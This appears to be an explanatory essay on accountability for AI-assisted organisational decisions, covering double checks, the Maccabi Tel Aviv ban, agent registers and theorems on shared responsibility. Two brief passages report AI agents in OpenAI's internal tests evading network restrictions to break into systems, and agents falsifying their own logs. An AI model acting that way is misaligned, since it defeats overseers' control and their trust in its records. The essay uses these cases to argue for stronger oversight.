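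When the rules required nurses to double-check a dose, doing so was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were an estimated 11% lower, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose although the rules didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have picked the doses they were unsure about and checked them properly. Since the checks weren't assigned at random, the nurses who chose to do them may also have been more careful to begin with. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

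Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies and judged the evidence insufficient. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. In a simulated setting, Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one, though many still got through.

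Two people can also review the same error together and miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff had made before the double check and could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step during the check but didn't recognise the mistake. The nurses were short of time because these were simulated emergencies, but four executives who agree on a figure in an AI summary may be overlooking an error in much the same way.

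Records of a double-check are a poor measure of how carefully people looked. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff carried out a median of only one of the seven items on the double-check procedure, but identified or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards. They were evidently paying attention without following most of the procedure. Nurses also sometimes complete the procedure without thinking about it.

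*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and how hospitals try to prevent it. Nurses are often interrupted, too busy or unable to find a colleague, and some think the dose carries little risk. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's work, according to earlier research cited in the review. Seniority could matter even more among the manufacturer's executives, because one of the four is the others' boss.

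A second check is most likely to help when the second person works from the evidence before seeing the first person's answer, has time to do so, and expects someone to review their individual performance. The manufacturer could ask its head of operations to estimate the new plant's capacity from the original documents, and only then show them the figure in the AI summary. If the two numbers differed, the executives could investigate why. Judgements, such as how much to pay for a more resilient supply, are harder to check this way because two careful people can disagree without either being wrong.

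### Do people feel less responsible when they use AI?

An approver may rely on the AI system as well as on colleagues. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI weakens what the philosopher Hans Jonas called the sense of responsibility. This means thinking ahead about how one's actions could affect oneself and others, as a good approver does before signing. It is separate from legal liability and blame.

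The article describes research on drivers of self-driving cars. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the situation to take over if something went wrong. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency, or feeling of control over what happens, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over. An executive could likewise sincerely accept accountability for a decision without reading the appendix.

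These results concern what drivers intended to do, and each driver was alone with one machine. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* comes closer to measuring feelings of responsibility, but there the lack of a meaningful choice weakened people's sense of having caused the crash. An approver with a real choice might not react that way. So the evidence that AI advice by itself makes people feel less responsible is suggestive but thin. Neither line of research tested whether the effect is stronger when several people approve the same advice.

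### How a doubt gets stuck

Extra approvers can also delay a warning. Suppose the analyst hears on Monday that the new supplier's subcontractor may be insolvent, and the company must sign the contract by Friday.

The analyst first has to decide whether a rumour is serious enough to report. If the company has never said what should halt a decision, waiting for better evidence seems reasonable, and Tuesday passes. The analyst then mentions it to the head of finance, who forwards the message to the head of operations, assuming that operations deals with suppliers. The head of operations is travelling. Everyone who has heard the rumour can truthfully say they raised it, but nobody has the job of finding out whether it is true.

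Raising a doubt can also hurt the person who raises it. An analyst who holds up the contract annoys senior people, and looks foolish if the subcontractor is healthy. If the analyst stays quiet and the subcontractor fails, the blame falls on many people or on nobody. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's "andon cord", which lets any worker stop the production line without punishment. They also propose that public summaries of a decision leave out the names of people who challenged it, so that junior staff can object safely.

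Sequential approval also causes delays. If four executives approve a paper one after another and each takes a day and a half, approval takes six days and misses a five-day deadline even if nobody objects. Most of that time may be spent waiting in inboxes. If the third executive finds a mistake and the corrected paper has to start again, the total becomes ten and a half days. The later someone sits in the sequence, the more time an objection adds, so the last approver has the strongest reason to let a doubt go. Sending the paper to all four at once would cut the wait to the time the slowest approver takes, and would also stop approvers from seeing earlier signatures.

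A trial at Meta, which owns Facebook, tested a simple way to shorten the wait. Meta's programmers can ask either a named colleague or a whole team to review a code change. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that when a request went to a team, each member expected someone else to deal with it. They divided 12,500 programmers into two groups. When programmers in one group asked only a team for a review, software also picked one person at random from the three reviewers it rated most suitable.

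Naming an individual reviewer cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers didn't spend significantly less time looking at each change, so they don't seem to have rushed. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant slowdown in changes that already had an individual reviewer. The trial shows that named reviewers start sooner, but it didn't measure whether they catch more errors. A similar reduction would shorten the manufacturer's six days to about 5.3, still too late for the Friday deadline.

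People sometimes see a warning sign early but don't grasp what it means. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on an account by a UN scientific panel. That brief account doesn't establish whether anyone reported the traffic to a superior. A low threshold for reporting odd events can help, because someone who receives several reports may notice a pattern that no single engineer could see.

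### The Maccabi Tel Aviv ban

In October 2025, false claims from an AI tool passed through several people at West Midlands Police, in central England, before reaching Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group. The group, which brings together the council, the police and other bodies, had to advise whether to ban supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match at Aston Villa on 6 November.

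Police officers briefed the group on 7 October, and its chair then asked for a clearer rationale for keeping the supporters away. The police commander in overall charge replied on 10 October with a letter about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that the letter contained inaccurate statements and lacked balance. It included the claim, for instance, that people had been "thrown into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee.

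On 16 October the group decided to exclude the supporters. After heavy public criticism, it met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and kept the ban. The police had written a longer report for this meeting. It repeated false claims from the letter and added that Maccabi had played West Ham United in London in November 2023. No such match took place. A police interviewee told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

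Cooke found that a commander prepared the report and the most senior level of the force approved it, but some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The advisory group then did not challenge it enough. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that the group's members wouldn't have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. Anyone who prepared, approved or reviewed the report could also have looked up the West Ham match in a minute.

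Cooke mainly blamed confirmation bias for the ban, because officers gave too much weight to whatever fitted their view of the Maccabi supporters. AI errors did not cause the ban on their own. The invented match appeared only after the first decision, and the police briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, although Cooke thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. He also criticised how forcefully the police argued their case, and noted the unusual number and seniority of the officers at the meetings. Adding senior people to a meeting can make it harder for the others to disagree.

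News that the force had used Copilot was then slow to reach the chief constable. On 1 December he told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping" and denied that it was the result of an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. The committee understood that people inside the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by then, but that nobody had told him. He corrected the record on 12 January, six weeks after the first question. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

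The inspectorate's final report recommended new guidance for members of such groups to declare any use of AI and treat its output as always needing human verification, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The next person in the chain would then at least know what to check. Without a declaration, the chief constable and the advisory group had no particular reason to treat the West Ham match differently from the rest of the report.

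On 14 January, the day Cooke published his initial findings, the home secretary said that "ultimate responsibility" rested with the chief constable and that he had lost her confidence (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026). He has since left the post. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police conduct watchdog, announced that it was investigating him and four others. A staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, a senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and the former chief constable may have failed to make sure it got enough scrutiny. The watchdog had not decided whether any of the five had a case to answer. The home secretary had named one responsible person within a day of receiving the findings, but more than nine months after the match, investigators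 were still working out what each person had contributed.

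## Why make one person answer for each decision?

The home secretary singled out the chief constable only after the Maccabi Tel Aviv decision had gone wrong. Supporters of single-point responsibility want organisations to name one responsible person before anyone acts, so that this person has a reason to check the AI system's advice while the decision can still be changed.

### The argument, step by step

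The case for naming one person per decision runs as follows:

1. Checking AI advice takes effort. (Empirical)
2. People make more of that effort when they expect to answer for the result. (Empirical)
3. The expectation weakens when several people share the approval. (Empirical)
4. Someone with a standing role, such as head of AI, is usually too far from any one choice to check it properly. (Partly empirical, because it depends on the organisation)
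5. Organisations should therefore make one named person answer for each decision episode. (A recommendation)

Good evidence shows that checking takes effort. Each double check took the hospital nurses 6.4 minutes, and people labelling data corrected fewer AI errors when corrections required extra work.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, argues that if a process is accountable instead of a person, "no one has sufficient incentive to maintain validation quality". This claim can be tested, but *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) provides only indirect evidence, because it measured how much autonomy software developers would give AI, not how well they checked its work. Higher accountability for a task was associated with lower odds of letting AI carry it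 out (an odds ratio of 0.82), but had no clear link with letting AI decide without the developer's sign-off (0.91, with a range of 0.76 to 1.09).

The experiments on monitoring automation support the claim about shared approval, but only partly support making one person answer for each decision. Sharing the job made people less careful when they expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, but not when they expected feedback on their own performance. This is a reason to make every checker answer for their own part, which an organisation can do without making one person answer for the whole decision.

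A better reason to choose exactly one person is that when responsibility is divided, some work is nobody's responsibility. If finance answered for the prices and operations for the plant, nobody would have to find out whether the new supplier's subcontractor was solvent. A person who answers for the whole move has to make sure that somebody checks. The analyst also knows whom to tell about any doubts.

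Whether someone in a standing role is too distant from each decision depends largely on how many decisions they answer for. An executive who works 1,600 hours a year and answers for 500 AI-assisted decisions has about three hours for each, if they do nothing else. If the company makes only five such decisions a year, the same executive could examine every one.

Even if all four premises are true, the recommendation follows only if two others are too. The named person's extra effort has to catch more errors, which it can't do if they lack the information, time or authority. The benefits also have to outweigh the harms of concentrating responsibility, such as unfair blame.

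### The fullest version of the proposal

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential decision have an identifiable owner, so that committees can't obscure who was responsible for it. The owner would have defined authority, and others could later ask them to explain the decision. They would have to be senior enough for naming them to be meaningful, and the organisation must not be able to hide who was responsible by replacing them. The proposal is not meant to hold one person responsible for the failure of a whole institution. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote it mainly for the companies building the most advanced AI, but they want hospitals, banks and manufacturers to adopt it too.

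The organisation starts a written record before it acts. The record covers where the evidence came from, any objections raised in advance and who raised them, who made the decision, whether it could still be halted or reversed, and the eventual results. An outside supervisor would read an AI company's full record, while the public would get a summary. At the manufacturer, the board could read the record.

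The definition of a decision has to include the earlier choices that made the final one hard to avoid. Releasing an AI model may be the last of hundreds of choices, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Similarly, the manufacturer would have to record both who approved the contract and who told its AI system to reject suppliers with less than five years of accounts.

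Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision being approved must challenge it before the owner decides. The record then shows whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number stopped. Frequent stops can mean that people are vigilant or that earlier controls are weak.

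If something goes seriously wrong, or there is a credible sign that the process failed, a review follows. The reviewers judge how the owner made the decision, because judging only results would encourage people to avoid hard cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps their death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients.

They expect problems if organisations adopt only part of this. If a review can't change anything, the name of the person responsible is "decoration". A subtler failure occurs when staff log a real objection only after the decision. The record then suggests that someone considered the objection, but it came too late to affect the decision.

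The idea builds on *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration*, in which Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) proposed that a person working with a language model should sketch an argument, try to prove it wrong and revise it, leaving a trail that others could audit. In the later paper, they also collect fifty older practices that resemble their measures. Under a Swedish rule of 1809, for instance, the king's decision was void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister answered for it. The researchers offer these practices as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI, and they say the theories they draw on don't establish this either.

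Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in organisations adopting the practice. Some of their claims need more support than they give. For example, they say that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign for their decisions and are no slower for it, but the careful check that a signature is supposed to encourage can take days.

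### A record for the supplier move

Suppose the manufacturer makes its head of operations, Anna Berg, the owner of the supplier decision. The chief executive first has to give her the authority to refuse the move. Her record could fit on a page:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 2 March. The AI system ranked forty suppliers. Analyst Lena Fox opened the price quotations and delivery records, but not the subcontractor's accounts. The new supplier ranks first, with moderate confidence, if demand stays above 80,000 units a year and the subcontractor stays solvent. |
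| Challenge | 9 March. Tom Reid of internal audit, whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings, objected that nobody had checked the subcontractor. Berg accepted this. Finance obtained the accounts, found that the subcontractor was close to bankruptcy, and asked for a second source of the part. |
| Decision | 20 March. Anna Berg approved the move on condition that the supplier signs up a second subcontractor. She expects demand of at least 90,000 units because customers have already ordered 85,000. |
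| Stopping and reversal | Berg can cancel until 1 May, when the company gives its old supplier notice. An engineer must confirm the new plant's capacity before then. The old supplier will dismantle its production line on 30 September, and moving back after that would take about a year. |
| What happened | Blank until 1 November, when Berg will enter deliveries, costs and demand, and compare them with the forecasts. |

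The person who decides can now see the conditions that were lost before they reached the chief executive's agenda. Fox also said which documents she hadn't opened, so Reid knew where to look.

If demand fell to 70,000 units in the second year and the move lost money, the reviewers would ask whether Berg had the evidence available, stated the uncertainty and answered Reid's warning, and whether anyone punished him for giving it. She could defend herself by pointing to the orders she relied on. Her defence would be much weaker if she had ignored Reid without writing down a reason, even if the subcontractor had survived.

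In practice, though, a bad result is the most obvious reason to review a decision. A careless decision that turned out well might never be reviewed unless someone noticed a fault in the process. The manufacturer could correct for this by also reviewing a few of its successful decisions each year.

### Hill's four parts of good executive judgement

Berg could complete every part of the record and still make a poor decision. Hill describes what an organisation needs to turn advice from people and AI into commitments it can justify. He calls this capability "executive judgement governance" and divides it into four parts.

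Boundary setting means specifying which jobs AI may do, on what assumptions, and when people must escalate a problem or stop using the system. Berg might let the AI system compare quotations but not confirm a plant's capacity. She also needs a way to stop the process if this rule is broken, because otherwise the rule gives her little control. For uses too new for anyone to know where the boundary should be, Hill suggests allowing experiments while limiting irreversible commitments. For instance, the manufacturer could start with a trial order.

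Interpretive challenge means testing the assumptions, omissions and value choices behind how people have framed a problem. For example, perhaps the company should renegotiate with its old supplier instead of moving. An AI system asked to argue against its own ranking may miss this option, because its objections can depend on the same sources and assumptions. Someone who has worked with the old supplier might see it immediately. Hill predicts that, in ambiguous situations, a challenge with an independent basis will preserve more of the important doubts and conditions than further outputs built on the same premises. He also warns that endless reframing can prevent a timely decision.

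Reliance calibration means giving each contribution the weight that evidence of its competence justifies. People fail to do this when they trust or reject all AI advice indiscriminately, or check only that it sounds plausible. Berg might rely heavily on the system's price comparison after testing it on past invoices, but give little weight to its assessment of a country's political stability.

The last part, authorisation with answerability, connects the commitment to someone who has the authority to make it, can inspect the reasons for it, can change or refuse it, and must explain it to a forum. Hill predicts that giving approvers better access to the grounds for a decision and real power to intervene will improve accountability more than adding another nominal approval. If an executive can't get an adequate account of the grounds, Hill thinks it may be better to make the commitment smaller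 or easier to reverse than to produce more documents.

Hill has not tested these predictions, and his theory only partly supports single-point responsibility. He wants identifiable authority for each commitment, but a board or committee could hold that authority, and different people could supply the four parts. He also says that different roles may be responsible for commissioning a system, maintaining its evidence, approving its use and acting on its output. Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule is stricter because one person must answer for the decision even when many contributed.

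### Giving responsibility to a role or committee

Organisations more often assign responsibility to standing roles, such as an owner for each AI system. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) describes a "model owner" who validates changes to the model and its prompts, a "data steward" who answers for the quality of its sources, and a separate approver who answers for consequential actions. At the manufacturer, a system owner could explain whether the ranking software worked as intended, but not whether the company should have moved its production. Berg would still benefit from having one, since she has neither the time nor the expertise to test every software update.

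A second option is a chief AI officer. In *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (2024, since updated with data to August 2026), Schmitt counted 258 organisations with a chief-level AI executive, up from 29 in 2022. About half had a dedicated chief AI officer, and in the rest the executive also covered a field such as data or digital technology. Schmitt argues for a dedicated role because departments gain from their own AI projects, but failures harm the whole organisation, so nobody has enough reason to invest in preventing them unless one executive answers for AI across the organisation.

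Schmitt argues that such an officer needs a seat on the top management team, a budget and formal rights to make decisions about AI. Without these, the appointment may make matters worse by adding another person with a partial claim to authority. Many organisations also seem to want the role more for creating value than for governance. Of 141 announcements of new AI executives, 83% mentioned creating value and only 23% mentioned governance or risk.

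Even a powerful chief AI officer would be an odd choice to answer for the supplier move, which is mostly about factories, contracts and demand. The officer may also leave before the results are known. Schmitt estimates that half of dedicated chief AI officers leave the role within 37 months, and the manufacturer may need four years to learn whether the move worked. Berg might leave too, but the record would still show that she made the decision and why.

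Committees are more useful for setting rules that apply to many decisions. In the charter template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a governance council decides how much autonomy AI may have for each type of task and which irreversible actions a person must always review. An AI governance officer, who reports to the chief executive, then takes charge of the policies. A company's council could decide which choices need a named owner and leave those choices to the owners.

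Many companies also use a RACI chart, which shows who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. By convention, only one role is accountable for each task, so the chart comes close to single-point responsibility. But it usually lists job titles and recurring tasks. If a new head of operations starts in June, the chart won't show who approved the supplier move in March. Microsoft's rules for releasing advanced models also don't tell an outsider who will make a particular decision, because they leave the final decision to certain executive officers "or their delegates", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

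*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) instead describes accountability as "shared but clearly distributed duties" that extend from developers to organisations and regulators. This view fits cases in which the manufacturer couldn't have known about a fault in the AI model. Both approaches can apply to the same decision. The developer can answer for the fault, the system owner for failing to test for it, and Berg for relying on the ranking without checking the facts that mattered most.

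### When an AI agent never stops deciding

So far, each decision has had a beginning and an end. Now suppose the manufacturer lets an AI agent buy parts, and every week the agent moves one percentage point of its orders from the old supplier to a cheaper one. After a year, more than half of the orders have moved. No single order was large enough to need approval, so the company has changed its main supplier without anyone deciding to.

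Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that the idea of a bounded decision does not apply to systems of several agents. One agent divides a goal into tasks and passes them to other agents, which may pass parts of them on again. The outcome comes from the whole chain, so there may be no single point that anyone can identify as the decision. Each agent keeps its own logs, which tend to record what it did but not what authorised the action. The agent at the top has little access to the others' reasoning, and the others lack the wider context.

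Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence that people need to reconstruct a decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. He judges that a system of fixed rules produces five of them automatically, a machine-learning model with a human reviewer produces one, and a multi-agent system produces none. These are his own ratings of types of system, not measurements from real companies. He excludes a single agent with a tightly defined job, so the manufacturer's purchasing agent might be easier to follow than a multi-agent system.

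Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that someone gave once and that keeps running, perhaps after that person has moved on. Their agent register would give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that the purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. Within the agent's continuous activity, people would then answer for the decisions to start and renew it, even though they never approve most of its actions. Hill similarly suggests that, for agents, the decision to examine may be the approval of a policy that governs a whole class of actions.

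Anna Berg could again be the owner for the purchasing agent. She might instruct it to "keep four weeks of parts in stock at the lowest price", limit it to approved suppliers and orders below €20,000, and have its authority expire after six months. But the agent could shift 26% of the orders in that time without breaking any of these limits, so Berg also needs a limit on the cumulative effect. If the agent had to stop once any supplier's share had changed by ten percentage points, it would stop in the tenth week, and Berg would have to decide whether she wanted a new main supplier.

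Berg can't watch every order herself. *HAIF* allows the owner of a highly autonomous system to check that the monitoring works instead of reviewing each output. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a separate system must log what the agent did, because agents in OpenAI's tests falsified their own logs.

Registers also go out of date. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* recommends that an owner's obligation continue until someone else accepts it, so an agent would not lose its owner when Berg changes jobs. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) points out that the people who configure agents also hold authority, and companies often leave configuration to vendor defaults and individual engineers. If an engineer sets how heavily the purchasing agent weighs price against reliability, the company should record who chose the setting as carefully as it records who approves its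 contracts.

Many companies would have to find their agents before they could register them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The survey had 418 respondents, and a company that sells security for AI agents paid for it and helped write the questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 82% figure as if the agents were unapproved, but a manager may have approved an agent that the security team doesn't know about. Singapore is already developing a register that will track agents' owners and activities, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026).

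A register resolves only part of Solozobov's objection. It shows who let an agent run, but not why a chain of agents placed a particular order. He therefore proposes that each agent record the task it received, the limits it checked, the work it passed on and the result, with identifiers linking the records. He judges that this would make four of the six kinds of evidence partly recoverable and none fully recoverable. The agents might also misreport their reasons, so he wants evidence from automatic checks to corroborate what they report. The scheme fails when part of the chain runs on another company's model, because that company may not reveal what happened inside it. Nobody has yet built or tested these extensions.

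Participants in the focus group in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) agreed that a human must always be accountable, but one predicted that "a single person on a huge system will not be accepted". That participant thought that either the AI supplier should pay for any damage or the organisation should employ enough people to oversee the system properly.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want more than one person involved when a system acts faster than people can respond. They class running such a system as an irreversible decision, allowed only if two people approve it in advance. At the manufacturer, Berg and the head of finance might both have to agree before an agent could sign contracts on its own.

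## What is lost when only one person is responsible?

If Anna Berg and the head of finance must both agree before an AI agent can sign a contract, either of them could have prevented any contract it signs, so both are responsible for it. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when people decide in turn, an organisation can rule out shared responsibility only by giving one person the whole choice at some point. An organisation that wants exactly one responsible person must therefore take power away from everyone else, and some of that power protects against mistakes.

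### A proof about shared decisions

Naumov and Tao represent a decision as a tree. Each branching point belongs to one person, who picks a branch knowing all the earlier choices. Every path ends in an outcome such as "move" or "stay". A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Diffusion occurs when at least two people are responsible for the same outcome.

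They call someone a "dictator" at a point in the tree if that person can bring about any of the possible outcomes from there, whatever the others do. Their main theorem is that if a process never produces diffusion, every path must pass through a point where somebody is a dictator. The dictator can differ from path to path. For example, a chief executive could send some proposals to finance and others to operations, and the recipient's answer would be final. But if only two people take part, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

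Suppose the head of finance can reject the supplier move or pass it to Berg, who can approve or reject it. If Berg approves, both are responsible, because each could have stopped the move. For only one of them to be responsible, the company would have to remove either the head of finance's power to reject the move alone or Berg's choice.

Giving one person the final say doesn't by itself make that person solely responsible. The US Congress can override a president's veto, so it can secure either outcome for any bill. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress doesn't override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law. Similarly, if Berg refuses the move and the chief executive could overrule her but doesn't, they are both responsible for staying with the old supplier.

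### Three approvers in a row

Now suppose the head of finance, the head of legal affairs and the chief executive must approve the move, in that order, and any of them can veto it.

If all three approve the move, all three are responsible for it. If the first two approve and the chief executive rejects it, only the chief executive is responsible for the rejection, because only the chief executive could have guaranteed the move. If the head of finance rejects it at the start, nobody is responsible for the rejection. The head of finance couldn't have guaranteed the move, since the other two might still have rejected it, and those two never got to decide. Nobody is responsible if the head of legal affairs rejects it either, because the chief executive might still have rejected it.

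| What happens | Responsible if three people can each reject | Responsible if Berg decides and the others advise |
|---|---|---|
| The move goes ahead | All three | Berg |
| The last approver rejects it, or Berg does | The last approver | Berg |
| The first or second approver rejects it, or advises against it and Berg agrees | Nobody | Berg |

A responsibility gap is an outcome for which nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025) give an example in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either. So if people are responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented on their own, neither is responsible for the execution, even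 if the prisoner later proves innocent.

Many people would find that absurd. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another view, that anyone whose action guarantees an outcome is responsible for it. On that view, the board is responsible for the execution and the head of finance for blocking the move. The gap still corresponds to a real excuse, because a head of finance who blocks a good proposal can always say that the others would probably have blocked it too.

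If the manufacturer's AI system screens suppliers and can permanently remove them, and Berg chooses from those that remain, then either the system or Berg could have prevented the choice of the winning supplier. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should, for now, probably pass to its owners and makers. Whoever wrote the rule excluding firms with less than five years of accounts would then share responsibility with Berg. She is solely responsible only if she can restore any supplier the system removed, which in practice means somebody has to show her the rejected ones.

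### Where the proof doesn't apply

Secret ballots fall outside the theorem because people vote without knowing how the others voted. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. But with three or more voters, no single voter can guarantee either result, so by the same test nobody is responsible for anything the committee decides, which leaves a responsibility gap.

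A companion result in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) is that, for yes-or-no decisions made with full information, responsibility gaps disappear only if the process gives one person the choice. This result no longer holds when there is a third option, although the diffusion theorem still does. The manufacturer usually has a third option, such as renegotiating with its present supplier, so it may be able to avoid gaps without giving one person the choice.

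The test also doesn't account for what people knew. "Full information" in the theorem means only that everyone knows the earlier choices. Under the test, a chief executive who had no way of finding out about the nearly bankrupt subcontractor is responsible for the move. The analyst who left it out of the paper is not, because the analyst couldn't approve or reject anything. Under most accounts of moral responsibility, the analyst would be responsible and the chief executive would not.

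Philosophers dispute whether responsibility requires the power to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt named this principle in 1969 and rejected it, arguing that a person who willingly does something can be responsible for it even if, unknown to them, someone would have forced them to do it if they had chosen otherwise. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about who had the power to prevent an outcome, which doesn't settle who deserves blame.

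### Responsibility without control

A company can formally assign a whole decision to one person while other people and machines determine the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the public blamed the nearest operator for the failure of a much larger system.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. Newspapers reported human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. The operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

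Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had known that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

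US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Elish points out that the rule has stayed the same for decades while automation has taken over much of the flying. A company could write the same rule for Berg without giving her any more control than those pilots had.

Supporters of single-point responsibility can reply that they require the named person to have real authority, and that Berg has weeks to ask questions, whereas the pilots had about four minutes. Naming a decision's owner in advance can even move responsibility to someone more senior. At Three Mile Island, a manager would have owned the decision to keep the plant running with a faulty pipe.

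This reply works only if companies name the right person. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful medicine. The blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to be the human in the loop. If the nurse has no time to check the recommendations, the hospital should name whoever set the nurse's workload.

Elish's cases don't show how often this happens, and in one of them it didn't. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most at risk of blame in the first days after a well-publicised failure, when people want a culprit but don't yet know the causes. A board could protect Berg by asking for her explanation immediately but deciding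 on consequences only after an investigation.

### Do people blame the human more when AI is involved?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member is an AI system than when it is another person. People often expect the reverse, that humans will escape blame by pointing at the machine. In four online experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that had made a mistake in processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than customers could repay. The team paired a person with either an AI system or a colleague, and nothing in the story suggested which member was at fault.

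Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the person was wholly responsible. The person's average score was higher with an AI partner in every experiment. The difference ranged from 7 points (47.8 against 40.8) to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two figures for the largest gap). The difference appeared whether participants judged someone else or imagined being the person themselves, and it was nearly as large for trivial filing errors as for falsified documents.

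Participants also saw the person as freer to choose than the AI system. In the experiment that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra blame. Participants saw less of a mind in the AI system than in a colleague, but this did not explain the extra blame.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that an even split would have been the rational answer, since participants had no reason to blame either side. This is debatable, because a person who can overrule an AI system arguably has more responsibility than one working with an equal, and a bank can't discipline software. The scale also didn't let participants blame the bank's managers or the company that supplied the system. The experiments covered only imagined lending mistakes, so they don't show how a real board would treat Berg.

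*Don't blame me* found that freedom to choose also affects how responsible the people being judged feel. Its 274 participants supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let each person choose from six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. When the drone crashed at the end, people who had been limited to one action felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. However, only the one-action group made better decisions than the others.

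Together, the two studies suggest how an unfair judgement could arise. Observers may assume that the human had a free choice, while the human knows there was no choice left. If the manufacturer had given its old supplier notice before Berg saw the paper, the board might hold her responsible for a move she could no longer stop. Her decision record would help her because it includes whether she could still stop the move when she signed.

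In the lending experiments, the human received the extra blame even though nobody had named a responsible person in advance, so leaving the role vague may not protect anyone from blame.

### Decisions made to avoid blame

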